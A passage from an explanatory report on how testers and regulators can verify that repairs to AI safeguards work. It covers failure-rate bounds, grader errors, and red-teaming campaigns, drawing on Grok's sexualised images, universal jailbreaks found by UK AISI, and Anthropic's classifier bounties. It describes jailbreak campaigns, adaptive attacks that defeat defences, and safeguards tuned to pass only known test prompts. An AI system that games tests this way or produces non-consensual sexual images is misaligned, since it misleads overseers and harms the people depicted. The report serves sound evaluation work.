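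Testers can use somewhat fewer prompts if they run the same ones before and after the repair. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this removes the noise that comes from one list being harder than the other. In an example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third, so the tester needs a third fewer prompts. The reduction depends on the same prompts being hard for both versions. It can be large if a few prompts nearly always failed before the repair, but it is small if every prompt fails rarely and at random.

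Reusing prompts also has a risk that doesn't arise when comparing two unrelated models. If the engineers saw the prompts while making the repair, the second score partly measures how well they blocked those specific prompts. The comparison also needs the old version, which an outsider can't test once the company has replaced it on a public website, unless the company kept a copy.

### What the tester believed beforehand

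Unlike a confidence bound, a Bayesian estimate uses what people knew before the test, by starting from a prior belief and updating it with the test results.

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a system still fails on 0.1% of requests or that it never fails. The company then tests 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. This result has a 5% probability if the system fails on 0.1% of requests and a 100% probability if it never fails. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 1 that the system is faulty become 0.05 to 1, and the regulator should now be about 95% sure that the system never fails. A more suspicious regulator, who started at 9 to 1 that the system was faulty, ends at 0.45 to 1, which is a 31% chance of a fault. The two regulators can agree on the likelihood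 ratio even though they still disagree about the system, so it is a useful number to publish.

Now suppose the faulty system would fail only once in 100,000 requests. It would pass the same test 97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.97, and a clean result raises the first regulator's confidence that the system never fails from 50% to 50.7%. A clean test can be good evidence for "bounded" because it makes frequent failures very implausible, yet be almost no evidence for "closed" because it barely reduces the probability of rare ones.

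Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean test can prove. The calculation compares a failure rate *p* with half that rate, as if a regulator wanted to know whether a promised halving had happened. When *p* is 1%, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which would lower the regulator's belief in the higher rate from 50% to 7%. When *p* is 0.1%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.77 and would lower that belief only to 44%.

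The evidential ceiling is Kaur's name for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Let *N* be the largest number of independent prompts that anyone could feasibly run, and let τ be the likelihood ratio that the regulator requires. A clean test can reach τ only if the failure rate is above roughly

*p*min = −ln τ / (*N* · (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here one half. With *N* at 100,000 and a τ of 0.5, which asks only that the clean result halve the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 requests. Below that rate, no fixed list of feasible size gives even this modest evidence of safety, however varied its prompts are.

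A regulator can set the threshold τ by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If leaving an unsafe system in use is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one unnecessarily, and the regulator starts from even odds of a fault, those odds should fall to 1 in 100 before the system returns to use. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security firm. Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the 1983 rule, so a reader can check most of it with a calculator. The inputs are more debatable. Kaur took the failure rates from sparse published estimates and chose a test size of 100,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues, whose tests section 1 described, drew more than three million answers from each model, but these came from only 313 requests and so were far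 from independent. Ten million independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold, and comparing *p* with zero instead of with half of *p* would lower it by another factor of two. Neither change would bring it to zero, which is what matters for "closed". Kaur's bound also covers adaptive testing, though the boundary can be lower for a procedure that separates faulty systems from acceptable ones more sharply than a fixed list does.

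A more surprising result in the paper is that a single failure can be evidence for a lower failure rate. One failure in 520 prompts favors a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a system at 1% should have failed about five times. A company that has claimed only an upper bound on its failure rate could fairly use this argument.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this limit with flight software long before they tested chatbots. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

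They also asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by repairing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six repairs. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 repairs to be good enough for the flight, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

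Littlewood and Strigini explain that such progress slows because frequent faults tend to be found first. Each later repair removes a rarer fault, which takes longer to find and improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. Repairs to a generative model probably follow the same pattern when they start from complaints. Prompts that many people use are reported early, and blocking them lowers the failure rate a lot, but leaves the failures that hardly anyone has reported.

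According to the same paper, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of failing before it has run for that long again. Applied to prompts, this means that after 3,000 without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000. A service with a million such requests a day handles 3,000 in less than five minutes.

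Most fix orders are easier to verify than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Nobody has asked for a rate of one in a billion from an image generator, and a tester can send it prompts much faster than one user would. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a program that gets one input a month in use, but can be tested ten times a second, needs only 16 days of testing on average to show a failure at the same one-in-a-billion level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the grader, which decides whether a generative model's output is wrong.

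Other statisticians and engineers reply that testers rarely start with no prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should put everything they know into the prior, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

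Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle, but they doubt that prior evidence is often strong enough. In one of their examples, an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe that claim before the test begins. A good track record doesn't add much either. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had closed four failure classes in four attempts would have an expected 83% chance of closing the fifth, assuming somebody had verified the first four.

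Their 2011 article adds that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since what people can claim depends on the system and the other evidence about it. They also recommend treating the "probability of perfection" separately, meaning the probability that a program has no fault of the relevant kind. This is closer to "closed" than any failure rate is. The evidence for it comes mainly from how engineers built the system. For a model that samples its answers at random, training alone is a poor reason to expect perfection, though removing a feature might be a better one. Anyone who relies on a prior has to defend it, and the company's confidence will carry little weight with an authority that has already seen the safeguards fail.

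### Prompts that resemble one another

All the bounds above assume independent attempts. Real test lists often violate this assumption because people write some templates and then reword each one. If a filter catches a template, it will probably catch most of its rewordings, so the tenth clean result from that template adds less evidence than the first.

The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

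design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between templates. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 520 prompts are ten versions each of 52 templates. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test is equivalent to about 274 independent prompts and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If ρ is 0.5, the test is equivalent to 95 independent prompts and the bound is about 3%. If every version of a template always gives the same result, ρ is 1, the test is equivalent to 52 independent prompts, and the bound is 5.6%.

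Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. In the example with a ρ of 0.1, the bound under that model is about 0.8%, between the uncorrected figure and the roughly corrected one.

Measured design effects can be much larger than 1.9. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its ρ was 0.258 and its design effect 5.90, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. If a safety test of the same size and design effect had no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.7%, instead of the 0.125% for 2,400 independent answers. Miller found that correcting for related questions roughly tripled the standard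 error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, but added only 10% on another.

Testers estimate ρ from the way failures cluster, so a clean test gives them no data for estimating it. They have to get the value from elsewhere, such as a test of the system before the repair, or assume a high value to be safe.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also related. They help find a rare failure on that prompt, but they are a poor substitute for new prompts. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question more often can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

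Companies do not always say whether they counted prompts or answers. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. If prompts are the unit, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Without that number, users can't estimate how often to expect a harmful answer. Across nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of failures and attempts, and none reported with the correlation.

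### Requests that the test left out

The second assumption is that the tester drew the prompts from the requests that users will make. Miller's formulas, for instance, treat the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. But usually someone wrote the prompts or copied them from a public list instead of sampling them.

In the notation of section 1, the probability *p(x)* that the system fails on a request *x* is the same for testers and users, but the share *q(x)* of requests that take that form differs. For example, an image generator might always fail when the user uploads a photograph and never when the user only describes a person in words. A tester who types a million descriptions sees no failures and can bound the failure rate on descriptions at 0.0003%. But if nine in ten users upload a photograph, the failure rate in real use is 90%. The bound is correct,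 and testing more descriptions would tighten it, but the failure rate in real use would still be 90%.

A clean result cannot rule out even an example this extreme. A bound on the failure rate for one distribution of requests gives no bound for another, unless the tester has a separate reason to think the system treats them alike. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software: the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

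*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards institute NIST, draws a related distinction. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A company that reports no failures on its list has measured something like benchmark accuracy. A fix order concerns at least generalized accuracy, and often covers requests that are not very similar to those on the list.

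Kaur tried to measure the gap by comparing AdvBench, another public list called HarmBench, and 9,089 real user queries to chatbots. Prompts within the public lists had textual similarity scores of about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. The two lists are therefore a poor sample of everyday use, though their designers never meant them to be one, and most everyday queries have nothing to do with harmful output. For a fix order, the more relevant comparison is with requests from people trying to get the forbidden material, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

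The company that runs the model can draw a random sample of real requests near the failure class from its own logs, and test both the old version and the new one on it. Such a sample would represent real use far better than any list an outsider could write. But after a repair, people who want the forbidden output change their requests and keep the changes that work. A sample from January can't include a phrasing that somebody discovers in March, so even a perfectly drawn sample bounds the failure rate only while users keep asking in the same way.

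## What counts as a failure, and who decides?

The calculations so far assumed that testers count failures correctly. This requires a written definition of the failure class and a grader who applies it to each output. Changing either can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur therefore treats a failure rate as a property of the whole test, including its scoring rule, not of the model alone.

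### Revealing clothes, nudity and consent

In January 2026, several groups estimated how many of the pictures Grok had posted on X were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which made the estimate of 3 million, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The same article gives The New York Times's own, deliberately conservative estimate of at least 41%, which covers only images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to identify people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and found them in 53%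 of images. The three samples cover slightly different days, so the different definitions may not fully explain why the percentages differ.

None of these definitions mentions consent, which is central to the fix orders about adults. CCDH cautioned that it had not analysed the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls all 3 million non-consensual. Many probably were, since Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies that called on Grok, the user was not the author of the original post. But that figure covers every kind of request, and nobody counted the images made without consent.

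A grader can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented, because the same picture could be abuse or something the person asked for. Testers can use photographs of people whose wishes they know, as the Brazilian inspectors did with a member of their own staff. But if that person agreed to the test, the resulting picture isn't strictly non-consensual. It shows only that the system will sexualise a real person without checking for consent. That may be the best definition of failure for a test, because a grader can apply it, though a company could fairly object that it also counts some pictures that harmed nobody.

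Clothing also has borderline cases. X had promised that nobody could use its Grok account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues report that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. CCDH's definition includes the bathing suits, a rule against nudity doesn't, and X's wording is ambiguous. If users who wanted bikinis switch to leotards, a count of "minimal attire" could fall much further than the harm does.

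Counts are easier to compare when the same group repeats them with the same definition. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This is decent evidence of a reduction on X, though X had also restricted image generation to paying users, which had probably changed the mix of requests. Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Euronews (2026) reports that on 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity.

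A broad definition of failure makes testing easier. If a system used to draw people in swimwear far more often than naked, a test that counts both as failures needs fewer prompts to show a change. A system that produces neither in 3,000 attempts has also passed the narrower test. But a company that must meet the broad definition will have to refuse many requests for harmless holiday pictures.

### When most flags are wrong

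Two numbers describe how well a grader applies a definition. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-flag rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly reports as failures. (Statisticians often give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-flag rate.)

Suppose 10 of a system's 10,000 outputs are failures, a true rate of 0.1%. A grader with 90% sensitivity catches 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, that adds about 100. The grader then reports about 109 failures, or 1.09%, more than ten times the true rate.

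Suppose the company repairs the system perfectly. The grader still reports about 100 failures, because it flags 1% of harmless outputs. The reported rate has fallen by only 8%, and chance alone often moves such a count by 10 in either direction. An authority that looked only at the totals would conclude that the repair had done almost nothing.

The same grader would barely distort an estimate like CCDH's 65%, where the failures far outnumber the false flags. But CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%. A grader that wrongly put 1% of images in that category would produce about 200 false flags in a sample of 20,000, so an automated count of such rare failures is unreliable unless someone checks the flagged images.

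If testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in terms of a failure rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

In the example, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. After the perfect repair, the flagged share is 1%, so the formula gives zero.

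In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for AI graders and show that uncorrected scores are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. The grader in the example overstates true rates below about 9%, a range that includes nearly any failure rate a company would want to announce after a repair.

But testers have to estimate the error rates, usually by having people label some of the outputs. Suppose they check 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate is about 0.7% at the lower end of that interval, seven times the true rate, and negative at the upper end.

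Lee and colleagues also give a variance formula, which puts the standard error of the corrected rate in this example at about 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.1% that the testers want to measure. Reducing it to 0.03 points would take roughly 290,000 graded outputs plus human labels on another 290,000 harmless ones. Testers with enough staff to do that could have them review the original 10,000 outputs instead.

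Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommenders, found that three of its four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because specificity there was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Doing so is reasonable for a rough estimate but risky as evidence that a class is closed. Even if the testers in the example knew the grader's error rates exactly, a system that still fails 0.1% of the time would get a corrected rate of zero or less about one time in five.

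### When the grader misses failures

If 3,000 prompts produce no flags and the grader is perfect, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.2%, because the 0.1% applies only to failures the grader can catch. In general, the bound on the true rate is the perfect-grader bound divided by the grader's sensitivity, so a clean test is useless when sensitivity is near zero.

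Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case close to that. Their company, Lumivate, runs a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, and an automated check decides whether each test conversation passes. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI model that scored them noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check never used its notes or scores. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't answer, or broke one of a few fixed rules. So an outsider needs to know both how good the grader is and how the company turns its verdicts into reported failures.

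A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would produce about 30 flags in 3,000 harmless outputs. A company that reports none should be able to say whether its grader rarely flags harmless outputs, rarely flags anything, or produced flags that staff dismissed by hand.

### Eight graders, the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left the definition to the grading program.

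To test what difference this makes, the researchers ran two attack methods on two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using the 520 AdvBench requests, and gave all 2,080 answers to each of eight graders. One grader looked for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counted every answer without one as a failure. Three were ready-made safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. For the weaker attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 failures, or 4.6%.

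On those answers, the graders' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, which sounds reassuring. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 failures, so the graders mostly agreed on the easy cases. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a grader that passed everything would have been right 95% of the time.)

| Grader | Missed, of 48 failures | Wrongly flagged, of 992 others |
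|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 9 | 8 |

The two models show what such errors could do to a claim about a repair. By the human labels, Llama-2 failed on 4.2% of requests and Llama-3 on 5.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. If these had been one system before and after a repair, the first grader would have shown the failure rate more than halved and the second would have shown it more than doubled. (The first difference was not statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for the number of comparisons.)

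Some of the disagreement came from different definitions. Of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. Other cases were mistakes. Of the 34 harmless Llama-3 answers it flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A grader that makes this mistake could penalise a good repair, because the repaired system would refuse more often and name what it was refusing.

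Scoring cutoffs mattered too. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5. The same ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% when every answer rated 3 or higher counted, and 1.3% when only answers rated 5 counted.

Wan and colleagues separate two possible grading criteria: whether the model did what the user asked, and whether the output could cause harm. They counted instructions for a serious crime as a failure even if the instructions wouldn't fully work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do damage, which excluded obvious jokes. The study had only one labeller, and another might have drawn these lines elsewhere, so its human labels are a reference point rather than the truth. The study also covers only text. An image grader would miss different failures, but someone would still have to choose a definition of failure.

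### Comparing the rate before with the rate after

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, meaning each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to.

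A comparison of two tests can be invalid even if both use the same grader. In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because most of its mistakes on the first are missed failures and most of its mistakes on the second are acceptable outputs flagged as failures. A repair that changes what the outputs look like can cause the same problem.

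The test prompts can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many broke no reasonable policy, including ordinary questions about how adult websites do business. If a company's list contains such questions and its grader counts any answer as a failure, the company can lower its measured failure rate by refusing them, without preventing any harmful output.

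A company that changes its definition of failure between the two tests fails the first condition. CCDH's 65% and The New York Times's 41% describe largely the same images, so a company that used the broader definition before a repair and the narrower one afterwards could have announced a fall of more than a third without changing the system. The two tests would not support a claim that the class is "reduced", though the second may still support a claim that it is "bounded", but only under the new definition.

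A company may have good reason to change a definition, for instance if an authority says that leotards count. It then has to regrade the old outputs under the new definition, so it needs to have kept them. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mismatched definitions are often impossible to reconcile afterwards without very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing data wasn't enough.

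The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't make a comparison reliable either if testers measure the grader's error rates on one system and assume they apply to both. Lee and colleagues show that reusing error rates is safe as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is really a failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer. In one comparison of two models on biology questions, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. The less accurate the grader, the more the formula magnifies any difference in its error rates between the two systems. Testers should therefore measure those rates separately on the old version and the new one.

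### Checking the grader

When failures are rare, the simplest remedy for false flags is to have a person review every flag. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would check 109 outputs before the repair to find the 9 real failures, and about 100 after it to find none. Bouchaud did something similar for the most serious category. An AI model had put about 2% of the 20,000 images in a group whose subjects appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

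Reviewing flagged outputs can't find the failures that the grader missed. Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs doesn't help much, because in the example only one of 9,891 is a failure. A better method is to collect outputs that people have confirmed as failures, mix them with other outputs, and see how many the grader catches. If it catches all 60 confirmed failures in a set, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of failures like those. It may still miss kinds of failure that the set didn't include.

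The person who reviews the flags can also be wrong, so a second grader should review the same outputs without knowing the first verdict or whether each output came from before or after the repair. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI grader's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. In one round of testing, Zhang and colleagues had their second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and 85 were confirmed. This is a good way to remove false flags, but it doesn't catch failures the first grader missed, so a test used to certify a repair also needs a second review of the outputs that grader passed.

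Both graders need the same definition, written before they see the results. Wan and colleagues labelled 520 answers as a pilot, used that experience to write and fix their criterion, and left the pilot answers out of the study. A company and an authority could do the same with a few hundred images, and agree on how to treat leotards, transparent clothing, and pictures that the system generates but blurs. If they disagree, the authority should decide, because the test is meant to show whether the company has met the authority's order rather than its own policy. If an unforeseen kind of image turns up later, the testers can report the failure rate with and without it.

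## How do testers find what a fixed prompt list misses?

When xAI and X repeated Offlimits' prompts in the Amsterdam case, Grok refused them, but by then the companies knew the prompts. Once a company has seen a fixed list, its system could pass by blocking only the prompts on it. A properly repaired system would also pass, so a clean result doesn't help an authority tell the two apart.

Engineers can tune a safeguard to a fixed test without meaning to. When they run the same test after every change, they keep the changes that improve the score, and some of those help only on that test. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who build safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that relying solely on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, where a safeguard does well on the test cases and badly on new ones.

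A fixed list also goes stale because users reword their requests after a repair. Kaur separates "behavioral safety", which is refusing particular formulations, from "structural safety", which is avoiding the harm however somebody asks for it. A list can measure behavioral safety, but a fix order requires structural safety. The gap between them can be large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the published defences it examined had done well on fixed sets of attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

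### Building a campaign

A campaign is a series of tests with a stated budget. An authority can plan one so that each stage uses requests less similar to those already covered by the company's repair. Suppose the authority wants to check a repair for sexualised images of real people, and its complaint file contains forty prompts that produced them.

Before testing begins, the authority decides what counts as a failure, who will grade, and what the testers may lawfully do. It also has the company freeze the version being tested.

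The testers begin by re-running the forty prompts, repeating each one because a single refusal proves little. If a prompt still fails one time in five, fourteen tries bring the chance of missing the failure below 5%. If any of the forty still produces the failure, the authority can stop there and save the rest of its budget. If none does, the authority knows only that the company has dealt with the prompts in the complaint file.

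Testers can next try held-out variants, which are requests of the same kind that the company hasn't seen. They can write new ones with different photographs and ordinary rewordings. The authority can also give the company only twenty of the forty prompts and keep the other twenty for the test. Anyone who knows the withheld prompts can go on using them in the meantime, so handing them over after a few days seems a fair compromise.

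Holding out all of one person's prompts is better than holding out a random selection from everyone's, because people repeat their own ideas and a random split leaves near copies in both the training and test sets. For one of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all by testers whose work was never used to train the safeguard.

The third stage uses kinds of request that the repair did not include. If every complaint concerns still pictures made from an uploaded photograph, the testers should also ask for videos, and for pictures of a named person without a photograph. The Guardian, for example, got videos of women undressing from Grok two days after X announced limits on image editing in January. The authority has to choose these kinds of request in advance and keep them secret, or the company will include them in the repair.

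The three failure rates are most useful when compared. If the system fails on 0% of the reported prompts, 2% of the variants and 20% of the other kinds, the company has probably blocked what it was shown. Similarly low rates in all three stages suggest that the repair covers more of the class. Testers should also run harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass all three stages.

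In the last stage, skilled people and automated tools test adaptively, choosing each attempt based on the model's earlier answers. The budget needs to be specific enough for others to repeat the test, for example six testers with 40 hours each, ordinary paid accounts, and 100,000 automated attempts, rather than just "extensive red teaming".

Testers also need a reason to try hard. Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000. The bounty rose with the number of forbidden questions a tester got answered and, in later rounds, with the detail of the answers. After Anthropic gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria, their submissions improved. Some people used the free access for other purposes, so to avoid overstating the testing effort, Anthropic counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused.

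It is harder to decide how much testers should know about the safeguards. OpenAI says in its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models that it gave outside testers its monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback on what its filters had flagged. Real attackers don't have this help. Ordinary users may rarely reach a failure found with it, but a campaign that finds nothing despite the help is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing without it. For a fix order, it makes sense to run both kinds of campaign and report their results separately.

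Testers then add every failure the campaign finds to the list of prompts they re-run after later changes. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran the attacks found in earlier test periods and carried out new rounds of automated red teaming. The re-runs check that old repairs still work, but only the new rounds can find failures the company doesn't already know about.

### Do repairs generalise?

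A repair generalises if it also stops failures that the engineers never saw. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this for attacks on language models. They took six known strategies for getting past safeguards and treated each as a separate attacker. For each strategy, they had a language model write 1,000 attempts similar to one successful example. They retrained a filter that checks incoming prompts on these attempts, then tested it on three models with new attacks whose harmful requests weren't in the training data.

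After retraining with one example per strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks like the examples and by 93.6% on modified versions of the same strategies. It refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. But 6.4% of the original success rate remained on the modified attacks, sixteen times the 0.4% that remained on the similar ones. A company that tested only attacks like the examples would have greatly overestimated how well the repair worked.

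The method of repair also mattered. Peng and colleagues compared five methods, including one that blocked prompts matching a set of text patterns. With one example per attack strategy, the patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on modified attacks than the retrained filter did. So two repairs can look nearly equal when testers re-run similar prompts but differ a lot on held-out variants.

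The study provides encouraging evidence about variants but little about the third stage of a campaign. The researchers had given the filter an example of each of the six strategies, so they never tested it on a strategy missing from the repair. They also generated the test attacks as fixed sets, whereas a real attacker would study the new filter and adapt to it.

More recent results suggest this difference matters. OpenAI's automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. The best attack it found got the model to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After further repairs, the same attack succeeded on none of them. This result covers only that attack, which the engineers already knew about.

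The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the same safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each one reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones.

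UK AISI had the inside information described above, so an ordinary attacker might have needed much longer. The system card also doesn't describe how the jailbreaks differed from round to round. But UK AISI still found jailbreaks in every later round, which shouldn't have happened if the repairs had closed the class.

OpenAI reports that on its own set of hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. This is good evidence that the failure class has been reduced, at least on that set. But Astra doesn't refuse the other 8.5%, so the model's training alone hasn't closed the class. The filters around the model may catch many of these requests.

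A company can't rely on a newer, more capable model to fix the failure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

### Long campaigns against strong safeguards

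*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a set of Anthropic safeguards that are among the most thoroughly tested. They are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The original design had one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer as it is written. The filters mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

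Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of that design and three successors. Testers had to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

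| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to break it. It refused only 0.05% of requests in real use, so it didn't pass by refusing everything.

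This result is impressive but less conclusive than it looks. The final version received far fewer attempts than the 2025 design. If it had been as weak as that design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would have found an average of 1.1 jailbreaks that work on all eight questions, and none about a third of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the bounties between the second system and the third, and the filters guarded different models.

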